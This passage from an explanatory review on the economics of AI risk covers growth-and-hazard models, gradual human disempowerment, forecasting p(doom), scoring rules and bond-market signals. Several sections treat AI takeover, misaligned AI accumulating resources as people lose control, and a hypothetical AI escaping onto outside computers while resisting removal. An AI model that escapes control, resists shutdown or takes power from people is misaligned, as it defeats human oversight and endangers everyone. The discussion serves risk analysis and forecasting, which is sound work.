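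In one version, the hazard rate is ε times the natural logarithm of consumption, where ε measures how dangerous growth is. Starting consumption is set to 1, the minimum that people need to survive, so the hazard rate starts at zero. If consumption grows at rate g, the hazard rate after t years is εgt and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−εgt²/2). Adding up these chances over all future years gives the expected survival time:

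√(π / (2εg))

The table uses an invented value of 0.001 for ε and also shows how likely people are to survive until they are a thousand times as rich as at the start.

| Growth | Expected survival | Time until consumption is 1,000 times as high | Chance of surviving until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 177 years | 138 years | 62% |
| 20% a year | 89 years | 35 years | 89% |

Quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected survival time. But people in the faster economy are more likely to live to see any given level of wealth, because they spend less time getting there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the same advantage of speed. In their model it can help people reach a safer world, whereas in this model each stage is more dangerous than the last and extinction is eventually certain.

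Because of the logarithm, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard rate, about 0.07 percentage points a year in this example. Growiec and Prettner consider this cautious, since in Aschenbrenner's original formula the hazard rate would grow exponentially along with consumption if nobody took precautions. But they have no data to estimate ε, and the formula puts no limit on the danger. It also leaves out technologies that make people both richer and safer.

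Starting consumption at the survival minimum makes the results look better than they should. If people began at 20 times the minimum, the hazard rate would be about 0.3% a year from the start, and expected survival would fall to about 130 years at 5% growth and 75 years at 20%. Growiec and Prettner also try a version in which the hazard rate levels off. If it levelled off at 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to survive about 1,000 years from then on, whatever the growth rate.

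It is also unclear why such a capable AI would ignore the danger. If it wanted people to survive, it would only need to change its beliefs, not its goals, to respond to evidence that pollution was killing them. The story is more convincing if the AI values consumption but not survival, or if its goals leave out the harm in question, such as people's loss of control over their own lives.

### Growth while people lose control

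People might lose that control without any AI seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competitive pressure to hand work and decisions to AI could cause this, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Companies, governments and cultures have mostly served people because they needed people's work and cooperation. As that need disappears, these institutions lose much of their reason to keep serving people.

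The losses could reinforce each other. In the conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy, and that this feedback could continue until people can no longer recover their influence. They count that outcome as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

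Total output could keep growing while the human share of it shrinks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a world in which people keep their property but AI systems accumulate robots and computers of their own. Suppose the human part of the economy starts at 99% of output and grows by 2% a year, while the AI part starts at 1% and grows by 20% a year. After 50 years, total output is about 94 times as large, but the human part has grown only 2.7-fold and makes up less than 3% of the total.

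People in this example are richer than before, so losing their share is not itself a catastrophe. It could become one if AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, or if governments came to depend on those companies and stopped listening to voters. Growth figures would give little warning. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which stock markets increasingly reflect industries where robots serve other robots.

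*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but argues that some people will still earn a good income from capital they own. The many people who own almost nothing would not have this income unless governments shared the gains. Owners also depend on governments to protect their property, and a pensioner who loses her savings can't go back to work if nobody hires people any more.

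*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that workers' share of income would fall to zero only under special conditions, such as machines being perfectly interchangeable with people at every task. A small share might be enough to live on. If it fell from 60% to 6% while output rose twentyfold, workers' total pay would double. But workers who earned 6% of income would probably have much less bargaining power than they do now, so the argument is a better answer to fears of poverty than to fears of losing control.

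*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is less confident that voting will protect people. It compares a government funded by taxes on AI to one funded by oil, which has less reason to look after its citizens because it doesn't need their work. It recommends taxing AI soon, while governments still have a reason to act.

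The comparison with oil supports only part of the argument. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, which suggests that people could lose influence without becoming poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The order of events may therefore matter a great deal, and countries that already have strong institutions might keep them.

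Kulveit answers such replies in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He accepts that governments can regulate companies and that culture can influence governments. But he argues that people who rely on one of these to fix another tend to forget that AI reduces the need for people in companies, governments and culture at the same time. Sceptics can answer that these links also help people, who start out with the money, the votes and the cultural influence and could use each to defend the others.

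Another objection is that people would notice and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI would keep progressing uninterrupted while humans slowly lost power. Millions of people who had lost their jobs might well interrupt that progress through elections or protests. Resistance is more likely if the losses are sudden and obvious than if each year is only slightly worse than the last.

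### The assumption that separates the results

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on whether anyone responds to the danger. With 2% growth and the best possible response, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If nobody ever gives up any consumption for safety, the same formula gives a 73% chance of surviving one century but only a 7% chance of surviving two, and extinction is eventually certain. Without any such sacrifice, doubling the growth rate to 4% cuts the chance of surviving the first century to 26%.

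The optimistic result therefore assumes that whoever controls the economy sees the danger, cares about human survival and is willing to give up output to protect it. The AI in Growiec and Prettner's model takes no such precautions. In gradual disempowerment, people may see the danger and want to respond, but they no longer control the wealth that growth creates. Slower growth would not make either scenario safe in the long run, but it would give people more time to restore their ability to respond while that was still possible.

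## How can a mixed view be stated so that others can use and check it?

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 15% chance of bringing radical prosperity by 2050, a 6% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by then, and a 79% chance of doing neither. Most of the usual ways to report a forecast would leave out part of her view, and she could look like a pessimist or an optimist depending on which one is used.

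### What the common formats leave out

Her p(doom) is 6%, but nobody can tell from that number alone that she thinks prosperity is more than twice as likely. Someone who expected no gains at all could give the same answer.

People also tend to quote a p(doom) without its date or conditions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions Irving's estimate of about 50%, which came without a date, and a 70% estimate reportedly from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure covers only three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so he may be less pessimistic than Irving despite the higher number. If he gave regulation or a slowdown a 60% chance and thought either would cut the risk to 10%, his unconditional estimate would be 34% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%).

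A single number can be much clearer than a phrase like "significant risk". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated a greater than 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which specifies the event, the cause and the date. He preferred to give a rough number because it helps others disagree productively. But his estimate doesn't cover the possible gains from AI.

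A growth forecast could make our forecaster look like a pure optimist. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, her 15% chance of a boom would have raised her 90th percentile, but her 6% chance of catastrophe would have been too small to show in her answers. A survey could capture both by asking for the chance that human economic activity ends, and then how fast the economy would grow if it continues.

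In the AI Impacts question, respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so she could express both her hopes and her fears. But the question is about "the long run", so there is no date by which an answer could be proved wrong. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it is unclear which disasters people have in mind when they assign a probability to "extremely bad" outcomes. In written comments, some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction.

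The group results are also easy to misread. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 academics' median answers for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These add up to 75%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. An example with three invented respondents shows how this happens.

| Respondent | Good | Neutral | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 10% |
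| Ben | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Cem | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medians add up to only 30%, because each column's median is unaffected by how high a probability the one person who thinks that outcome likely gives it. The means add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but they represent a more undecided view than anyone in the group holds.

Means and medians also differ when a few people give very high answers. If five people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is almost 16%. The 2023 survey's general question on extinction or similar disempowerment had nearly the same result, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives weight to the worried minority, which is appropriate if they might know something others don't, but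 a few careless answers can push it up. A survey should publish both, and preferably the whole spread of answers.

### The Dallas Fed's chart

A chart can show prosperity and catastrophe side by side. In a June 2025 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr drew four paths for American output per person up to 2050. One line continues the historical growth rate of about 1.9% a year, and another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. A third shoots upwards as machines learn to produce everything, and a fourth drops to zero as machines drive humanity extinct.

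Wynne and Derr called the two extreme lines hypothetical and wrote that little evidence supported putting much weight on either. They considered the extra 0.3 points more reasonable and said it would make a difference of only a few thousand dollars per person in 2050.

The chart spread more widely than those qualifications. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* listed extinction, infinite wealth and slightly faster productivity growth together in its headline. Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the extreme lines were not based on any model or data. That is true, but a drawing can still fairly explain what people are arguing about.

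A bigger problem is that the chart has no probabilities. "Little weight" could mean 5% or one in a million, which would justify very different policies. The chart also leaves out most of the futures that economists disagree about. The 0.3 points is the low end of a Goldman Sachs range, with a median estimate of 1.5 points and a high of 3. Over ten years, these would leave output per person about 3%, 16% or 34% higher than otherwise, but the chart shows nothing between the 3% and infinity.

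### A probability tree

Growiec and Prettner derive their formula for p(doom) from a probability tree that also gives the chances of better outcomes. The tree uses four probabilities, for the arrival of transformative AI (p₁), a takeover (p₂), misalignment from the start (p₃) and a failure to correct the AI's goals later (p₄).

With values of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 19.5%, of which 9 points come from AI that is misaligned from the start and 10.5 from AI that goes wrong later. The chance of cornucopia, or abundance under an aligned AI, is

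p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) = 10.5%

The table compares this with two other sets of values from the paper.

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | Transformative AI without takeover | Cornucopia | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 80% | 18% | 1.6% | 0.38% |

Two people with the views in the top two rows would both report a p(doom) of about 20%. One thinks transformative AI may well not arrive in the period. The other is certain that it will, but expects people to stay in charge and the economy to grow somewhat faster, though not explosively.

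Growiec and Prettner set these rows beside the published estimates of Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and the superforecasters, in that order. They warn that the four values are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to those people.

The tree can also show which disagreements matter most. In the middle row, halving the chance of a takeover halves both catastrophe and cornucopia. Halving p₄ instead lowers catastrophe to about 14% and raises cornucopia to about 16%, while halving p₃ lowers catastrophe only to 17% and raises cornucopia only to 13%. If both kinds of progress are equally hard, a person with these beliefs should therefore care more about keeping AI correctable than about getting its goals right at the start.

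The tree covers only catastrophes that involve a takeover, so it leaves out cases such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total. Carlsmith likewise treats estimates from his chain of premises as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

Long chains can also produce low answers by accident. Six steps at 80% each give only 26%, and a person reluctant to go above 80% on any step can't get a higher result. Carlsmith tried to counter such effects by restating his argument with fewer premises and by framing it around good outcomes as well as bad ones. Anyone who fills in a tree can do the same. If a person gives misalignment 30% but, a week later, gives successful alignment only 50%, at least one of the answers depends on the wording.

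### How wording changes the numbers

Wording has a large effect even on experts' forecasts. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other researchers, asked the same kind of question about every occupation, gave 2116 as the date for the same chance. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, but it may be partly because the second group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, while the first group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

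Summaries of a survey can change the wording again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the same 69-year gap but describes the earlier milestone as AI that can carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply.

The format of the answer also affects the forecast. Some of the researchers gave the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers came to 17 years. Others gave the chance of this happening within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and their answers implied that the chance would reach 50% in 34 years.

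*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts extinction question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Several differences could have contributed to this gap, and nobody can tell how much each one did. People who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are probably more worried than most, and AI had improved since 2023. The organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" progress to the question, and respondents chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number. Ranges can inflate low answers. For example, if the lowest range were 0–20% and everyone in it were counted as 10%, an answer of 0.1% would be recorded as a hundred times higher.

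In the most extreme example, an experiment with college graduates, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who gave the low estimates had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something tiny, because a person who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She knows of only one study that has found people giving much higher numbers than they believe. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave a higher median (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%). Her reply is convincing about what the researchers meant.

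The conditions that experts assume can also change their forecasts a lot. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome fell from 18 to 5 when the experts assumed that people would take practical precautions. A headline that left out this assumption could make the same experts sound either alarmed or fairly calm, depending on which number it reported.

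Even forecasting specialists can misreport the question they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported that its expert panel, LEAP, gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. The institute corrected its wording after a reader criticized it, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

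### Why extinction forecasts are hard to reward

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If our forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is 6% and reports q, her expected score is

0.06(1 − q)² + 0.94q²

This is lowest when q is 0.06, so honesty is her best strategy. But she won't care about her score if everyone dies, so only the second term matters to her. That term is lowest when q is zero, so the rule rewards her for ruling out extinction, even though it was designed to reward honesty.

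Growiec and Prettner cite a warning that forecasts on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, are probably too optimistic because "points won't matter if everybody dies". In March 2026, Metaculus users gave an average probability of 5% to extinction or near-extinction by 2100, including about 3 percentage points from AI. They evidently have motives besides points, such as wanting to be helpful, but nobody knows how much higher their estimates would be if points mattered even after a catastrophe. Bets have the same problem, but interest rates may be somewhat informative because people save and borrow before any catastrophe happens.

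Forecasters who prefer to give a range, such as 10 to 25%, are even harder to reward. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that no scoring rule can make an honest range strictly better than every other answer. A rule that never penalises honesty has to give every answer the same score. The proof assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how anyone will use her range, so she may be unable to tell which of two reports would score better. People can still publish ranges to show how unsure they are, but tournaments have good reason to insist on single numbers.

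Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two teams and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

A question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century illustrates the method. Anna, Bob and Charlie can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could win by all answering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and everyone who does it reaches the same answer, they have to do it too to win.

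The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a test of reciprocal scoring on questions that had answers. In the test, 1,284 people recruited online did ten forecasting tasks. Those scored reciprocally were significantly more accurate than those given no reward for accuracy. They were slightly less accurate than people rewarded for matching the real outcome, but that difference was not statistically significant. According to the review, the experiment more closely resembled a related method, in which forecasters are scored against a stand-in for the true answer, than reciprocal scoring itself.

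In another study, superforecasters predicted how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so the review concludes that this study only demonstrates how to use the method.

Extinction from AI is a much harder case. A superforecaster who privately puts the risk at 6% but expects the other team's median to be 0.4% will earn more by reporting 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other, but nobody has a record on extinction. People who study the question carefully don't reach the same answer either. The eight-week discussion ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. Teams of sceptics would probably settle on a low number and teams of safety researchers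 on a high one, and both would win prizes.

Organisers can also reward accurate predictions that can be checked soon. The 2022 tournament on existential risk promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes. People could then give more weight to the long-run views of whoever did best on those questions.

It takes many questions to identify good forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds that even 100 are too few to pick out the best reliably. In a tournament of 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50%, a perfect forecaster always answers 50%. A rival who always answers 40% or 60% still has about a 14% chance of getting a better total Brier score, so about four out of 30 such rivals should finish ahead of her. Superforecasters have stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, which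 is much better evidence of skill, but only at forecasting ordinary events a year or so away.

Short-run questions can also help directly if sceptics and worried experts expect different answers, but so far even the best ones seem likely to close very little of the gap between them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest also rewarding people for predicting which questions and explanations other forecasters will find most informative. They accept that this might improve forecasts only modestly, and only for one to five years ahead, but think it would still be worthwhile with so many lives at stake.

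A forecaster can answer conditional questions about how likely a catastrophe is with and without a certain policy, but the difference between the answers doesn't measure the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues use the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still expect more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when a pandemic is severe.

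Catastrophe could be more likely when governments regulate AI than when they don't, even if regulation never increases the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, in which case regulation cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. If AI turns out to be mild, the risk is 1% with or without regulation. Governments regulate 80% of the time if AI is dangerous but only 10% of the time if it is mild. The chance of catastrophe is then about 14% given regulation and 3% without it.

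Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same at first. This removes the confusion but makes the answer harder to check, since the policy probably won't be introduced that way. Ordinary conditional forecasts can be checked only if the condition comes true. They work best when the condition has a reasonable chance of happening soon and people would survive the outcome to check the forecast.

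### A filled-in example

Here is how the forecaster from the beginning of the section might state her view in October 2026. All her numbers are invented.

She defines transformative AI as machines that can do at least 95% of today's paid work as well as people and at no greater cost. She gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. Radical prosperity means that world output per person grows by at least 10% a year for five years in a row before the end of 2050. Catastrophe means that by the same date AI has killed everyone, or AI systems make the decisive choices and people can no longer reverse them. A takeover counts as a catastrophe even if the AI treats people well, and a boom that ends in catastrophe counts only as a catastrophe.

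| Outcome by the end of 2050 | If transformative AI arrives by 2040 | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical prosperity | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 1% | 6% |
| Neither | 59% | 99% | 79% |

Of the 11%, she attributes 3 points to extinction and 8 to loss of control. The 1% covers terrible weapons that people might build with weaker AI.

She also names two events that would change her forecast if they happened by the end of 2028. One is that AI completes at least 80% of a fixed sample of office projects that took skilled professionals a year, for no more than the professionals cost. She gives this a 25% chance. If it happens, she will raise the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 50% to 80%, which raises the chance of prosperity to 24% and of catastrophe to 9%. If it doesn't, she will lower the chance of transformative AI to 40%, which gives a 12% chance of prosperity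 and a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The other event is a report from an independent evaluator, such as METR, that an AI system escaped onto outside computers and kept running for a month while people tried to remove it. She gives this a 50% chance if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 15% chance otherwise, or about 17% overall. By itself, such a report would raise her probability of catastrophe from 6% to about 18%, and no report would lower it to about 4%.

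Anyone can score her two predictions for 2028 and check whether she then changed her other numbers as she promised, though nobody will ever score her 3% probability of extinction.

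## Can market prices tell us which outcome investors expect?

Real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make people much richer or to kill everyone, so a rise would not by itself show which outcome they expect. Long-term rates in 2026 look too low for investors to be confident of either outcome, but they are compatible with many of the forecasts described so far.

### One interest rate, two explanations

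Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either prosperity or catastrophe from AI would raise real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. Someone who expects to be rich in 2045 has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has even less. If enough people expect either outcome, they save less and try to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings.

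A standard rule in economics puts this roughly as

r ≈ ρ + γg + h

where r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and h is the yearly hazard of extinction. As before, ρ is the discount rate and γ is risk aversion.

With a discount rate of 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction hazard, the real rate is 3%. If it rose to 7%, investors might expect growth of 6%. They might instead still expect 2% growth but see a 4% chance of extinction every year, which would give humanity a 45% chance of surviving 20 years. Growth of 4% and a 2% hazard would also fit.

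Chow and colleagues calculate that growth of 30% a year would push the real interest rate to 31%, but this assumes that investors are certain of the boom. Suppose they instead see a 10% chance that money will be worthless in 30 years, because everyone is either dead or has everything they want. A bond that pays out in 30 years would lose 10% of its value, which would raise its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points a year (−ln 0.9 / 30 ≈ 0.0035). Even a 50% chance would raise it by only 2.3 points.

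Interest rates may also not rise much even if investors expect rapid growth. People who don't know whether AI will make them richer or poorer may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Growth also has little effect on rates if people mainly care about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep giving them reasons to want more money. Chow and colleagues found that extinction risk raises rates in all the models they reviewed, so if growth has little effect on rates, a sharp rise would be a sign that investors fear extinction.

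### Evidence from growth and mortality

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth by comparing ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years. Among countries with inflation-linked government bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, which gave estimates from about 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53. This average corresponds to γ in the rule, so a 4-point rise in the real rate would require 7 or 8 points of extra growth.

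The link is loose, as changes in expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues also left out cases in which growth forecasts moved by more than half a point between surveys, so their results are a poor guide to what a jump to 30% growth would do. They concluded that higher expected growth causes higher rates, but had not finished the part of their 2023 draft meant to show this with data on new patents. Their June 2026 version again finds that real rates are correlated with both expected and actual growth across countries, according to the latest revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025).

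The evidence on mortality mostly concerns individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People with the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college if they learned earlier that they had the gene.

It makes sense that people prepare less for a future they don't expect to see, but none of these studies measured an effect on interest rates. Someone who expects to die young may also still save for her children, but extinction would remove that reason to save. Cold War research is closer to the AI case, but its results conflict. Chow and colleagues report that Americans saved more when they thought nuclear war was more likely, while a comparison of 19 rich countries suggested the opposite.

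### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that news about AI changes investors' expectations. They measured how yields on American government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. These bonds have no direct connection to AI, so a consistent movement would suggest that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy.

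Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders already had access to the model. To see whether this could be a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a movement this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Over 30 days on either side, it would happen 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out coincidence.

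The arrival date for general AI in a Metaculus forecast moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to bring general AI closer. No single release explains the result, but the result is no longer statistically significant if certain pairs or trios of releases are left out.

Under the simple rule, yields should have risen if the news made investors more confident of a boom or a catastrophe. Taken literally, the fall in yields means that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, with γ at 2, or the yearly chance that investors assign to an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the rule multiplies growth by γ.

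Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large. Over all 30 releases, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points. Their initial estimate would then have been at least 2.9% a year, or about 58% over 30 years, which is hard to believe.

Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds also suggests that something else was affecting prices. If investors change their minds only about the chance that money will become worthless, both kinds of bond should gain or lose the same percentage when they are due on the same date. Instead, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years or more. Investors may have come to expect lower inflation.

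Andrews and Farboodi also discuss how good news about AI could lower interest rates. The people who gain most may already be rich and save most of what they gain. Or the gains may go to shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds worry about their wages. The economist Caleb Maresca modeled the second case, with growth rising from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falling to nearly zero, as Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports.

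*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, suggests instead that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of this insurance mostly moved as it did around random dates.

Market reactions to a model may depend as much on who profits from it as on what it can do. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone could download. This fits the explanations based on who gets the gains, though other differences between open and closed releases could also be responsible.

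Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, and that their data can't settle what investors think it will do.

### How much does a low rate rule out?

In May 2026, market prices implied a real interest rate of about 2% for the period from five to ten years ahead, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*. By the simple rule, a discount rate of 1% and growth of 1% per person would be enough to explain that rate. Investors who confidently expected 30% growth in the early 2030s would demand a far higher rate.

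More moderate forecasts would barely change the real interest rate. The safety leaders' median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 comes to about 0.4% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which would add at most 0.4 points to the real rate. Economists expect growth to be about one percentage point higher if AI progress is rapid, but they give that scenario only a 14% chance, so it would add about 0.14 points with γ at 1. Nobody knows the discount rate accurately enough to detect effects this small.

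Other things move rates at least as much. Rates rise when governments borrow more and fall when people save more for a long retirement. Borrowing to build data centres also raises rates, even if the AI later disappoints. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. Horwich (2026) reports in a Minneapolis Fed article, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, that this investment is pushing rates up but that weaker housing investment is offsetting it for now.

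A boom might also raise interest rates much less than the simple rule predicts. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model that leaves out catastrophe. In it, people save heavily because they are unsure whether the boom will come, so rates rise only moderately.

Investors may be wrong. In the online post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues argued that low rates meant either that transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or that markets were badly underestimating it. In the second case, an investor could profit by betting against long-term bonds. For example, if the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity rose from 2% to 6%, its price would fall by about 70%.

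An investor who bets that AI will push up interest rates would profit only if other investors came to share her view in time. This is a reasonable way to bet on a boom, because a few years of accelerating growth would probably persuade many of them. If extinction came without warning, she would gain nothing. She could instead borrow money and spend it while she was alive, but few banks would lend her much more than they expected her to repay. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect a boom soon than that they see little risk of catastrophe.

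### Assets that could separate the outcomes

An inflation-linked bond pays the same amount whether people are rich or poor. A bond that paid a fixed share of national income would pay more after a boom, so its price could help show which outcome investors expect. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with γ at 1 and each payment due in 20 years.

| | Ordinary expectations | 4 points more growth | 4% yearly chance of extinction |
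|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| Price today of $100, adjusted for inflation | $55 | $25 | $25 |
| Price today of a share of income now worth $100 | $82 | $82 | $37 |

The inflation-linked bond loses the same amount whether investors expect a boom or fear extinction. The income-linked bond keeps its value if they expect a boom, because the larger payment makes up for the higher interest rate, but it loses more than half its value if they fear extinction.

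This works so neatly only because γ is 1. If γ were 2, two extra points of growth would raise the interest rate as much as a 4% extinction hazard. The income-linked bond would then lose about a third of its value in the boom and 55% under the threat of extinction. Without knowing γ, an investor who saw it lose 40% couldn't tell whether the cause was the boom or the threat of extinction.

Company shares already offer a claim on future income, but Chow and colleagues explain why their prices are hard to interpret. The profits from a boom might go to companies that are not on the stock market, or governments might take them. The prospect of a boom also raises both expected profits and the interest rate that investors use to value them, which push share prices in opposite directions. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, price movements in the S&P 500 and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around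 AI model releases were mostly similar to those around random dates.

Land prices are similarly hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that land could become extremely valuable if AI could replace workers but not land, and that fear of extinction would lower its price. The appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that people who expected a disaster would bid up the price of things they could enjoy immediately. But people who expected to be rich might also take holidays sooner, so higher prices for such things would be a useful sign of fear only if share and land prices fell at the same time.

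A contract could also pay out only after a boom, for example $100 in 2046 if world output had grown by at least 30% in any year before then. Investors could compare its price with that of an inflation-linked bond that paid $100 on the same date. Both would be worthless if humanity went extinct first, so the chance of extinction would cancel out, and the comparison would show how likely investors thought a boom was if people survived.

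Even this price would not directly show the probability of a boom, because $100 would matter much less to people after one. Suppose investors give the boom a 20% chance and think money will then be worth a tenth as much to them. The contract would cost only 2.4% as much as the bond (0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024), and someone who took the 2.4% for a probability would wrongly conclude that investors had almost ruled out a boom.

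Researchers can infer investors' fear of extinction only from assets that lose value because of it. Expectations of an AI takeover that left people alive would be even harder to detect in prices. Investors who expected the AI to respect existing property might price bonds and shares as they would before an ordinary boom, while those who expected it not to would price them as though everyone were going to die.

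## How much risk of extinction would the gains justify?

If AI only made people richer, the gains would justify an extinction risk of about 2 to 10% under standard economic assumptions. If it also doubled lifespans, they would justify roughly 27 to 34%. At these break-even risks, someone would be indifferent between using the technology and forgoing it. Published figures vary much more, from less than one in 100,000 to over 90%. Most of that variation comes from different assumptions about the value of wealth and life, not from disagreement about AI.

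### Money and life on one scale

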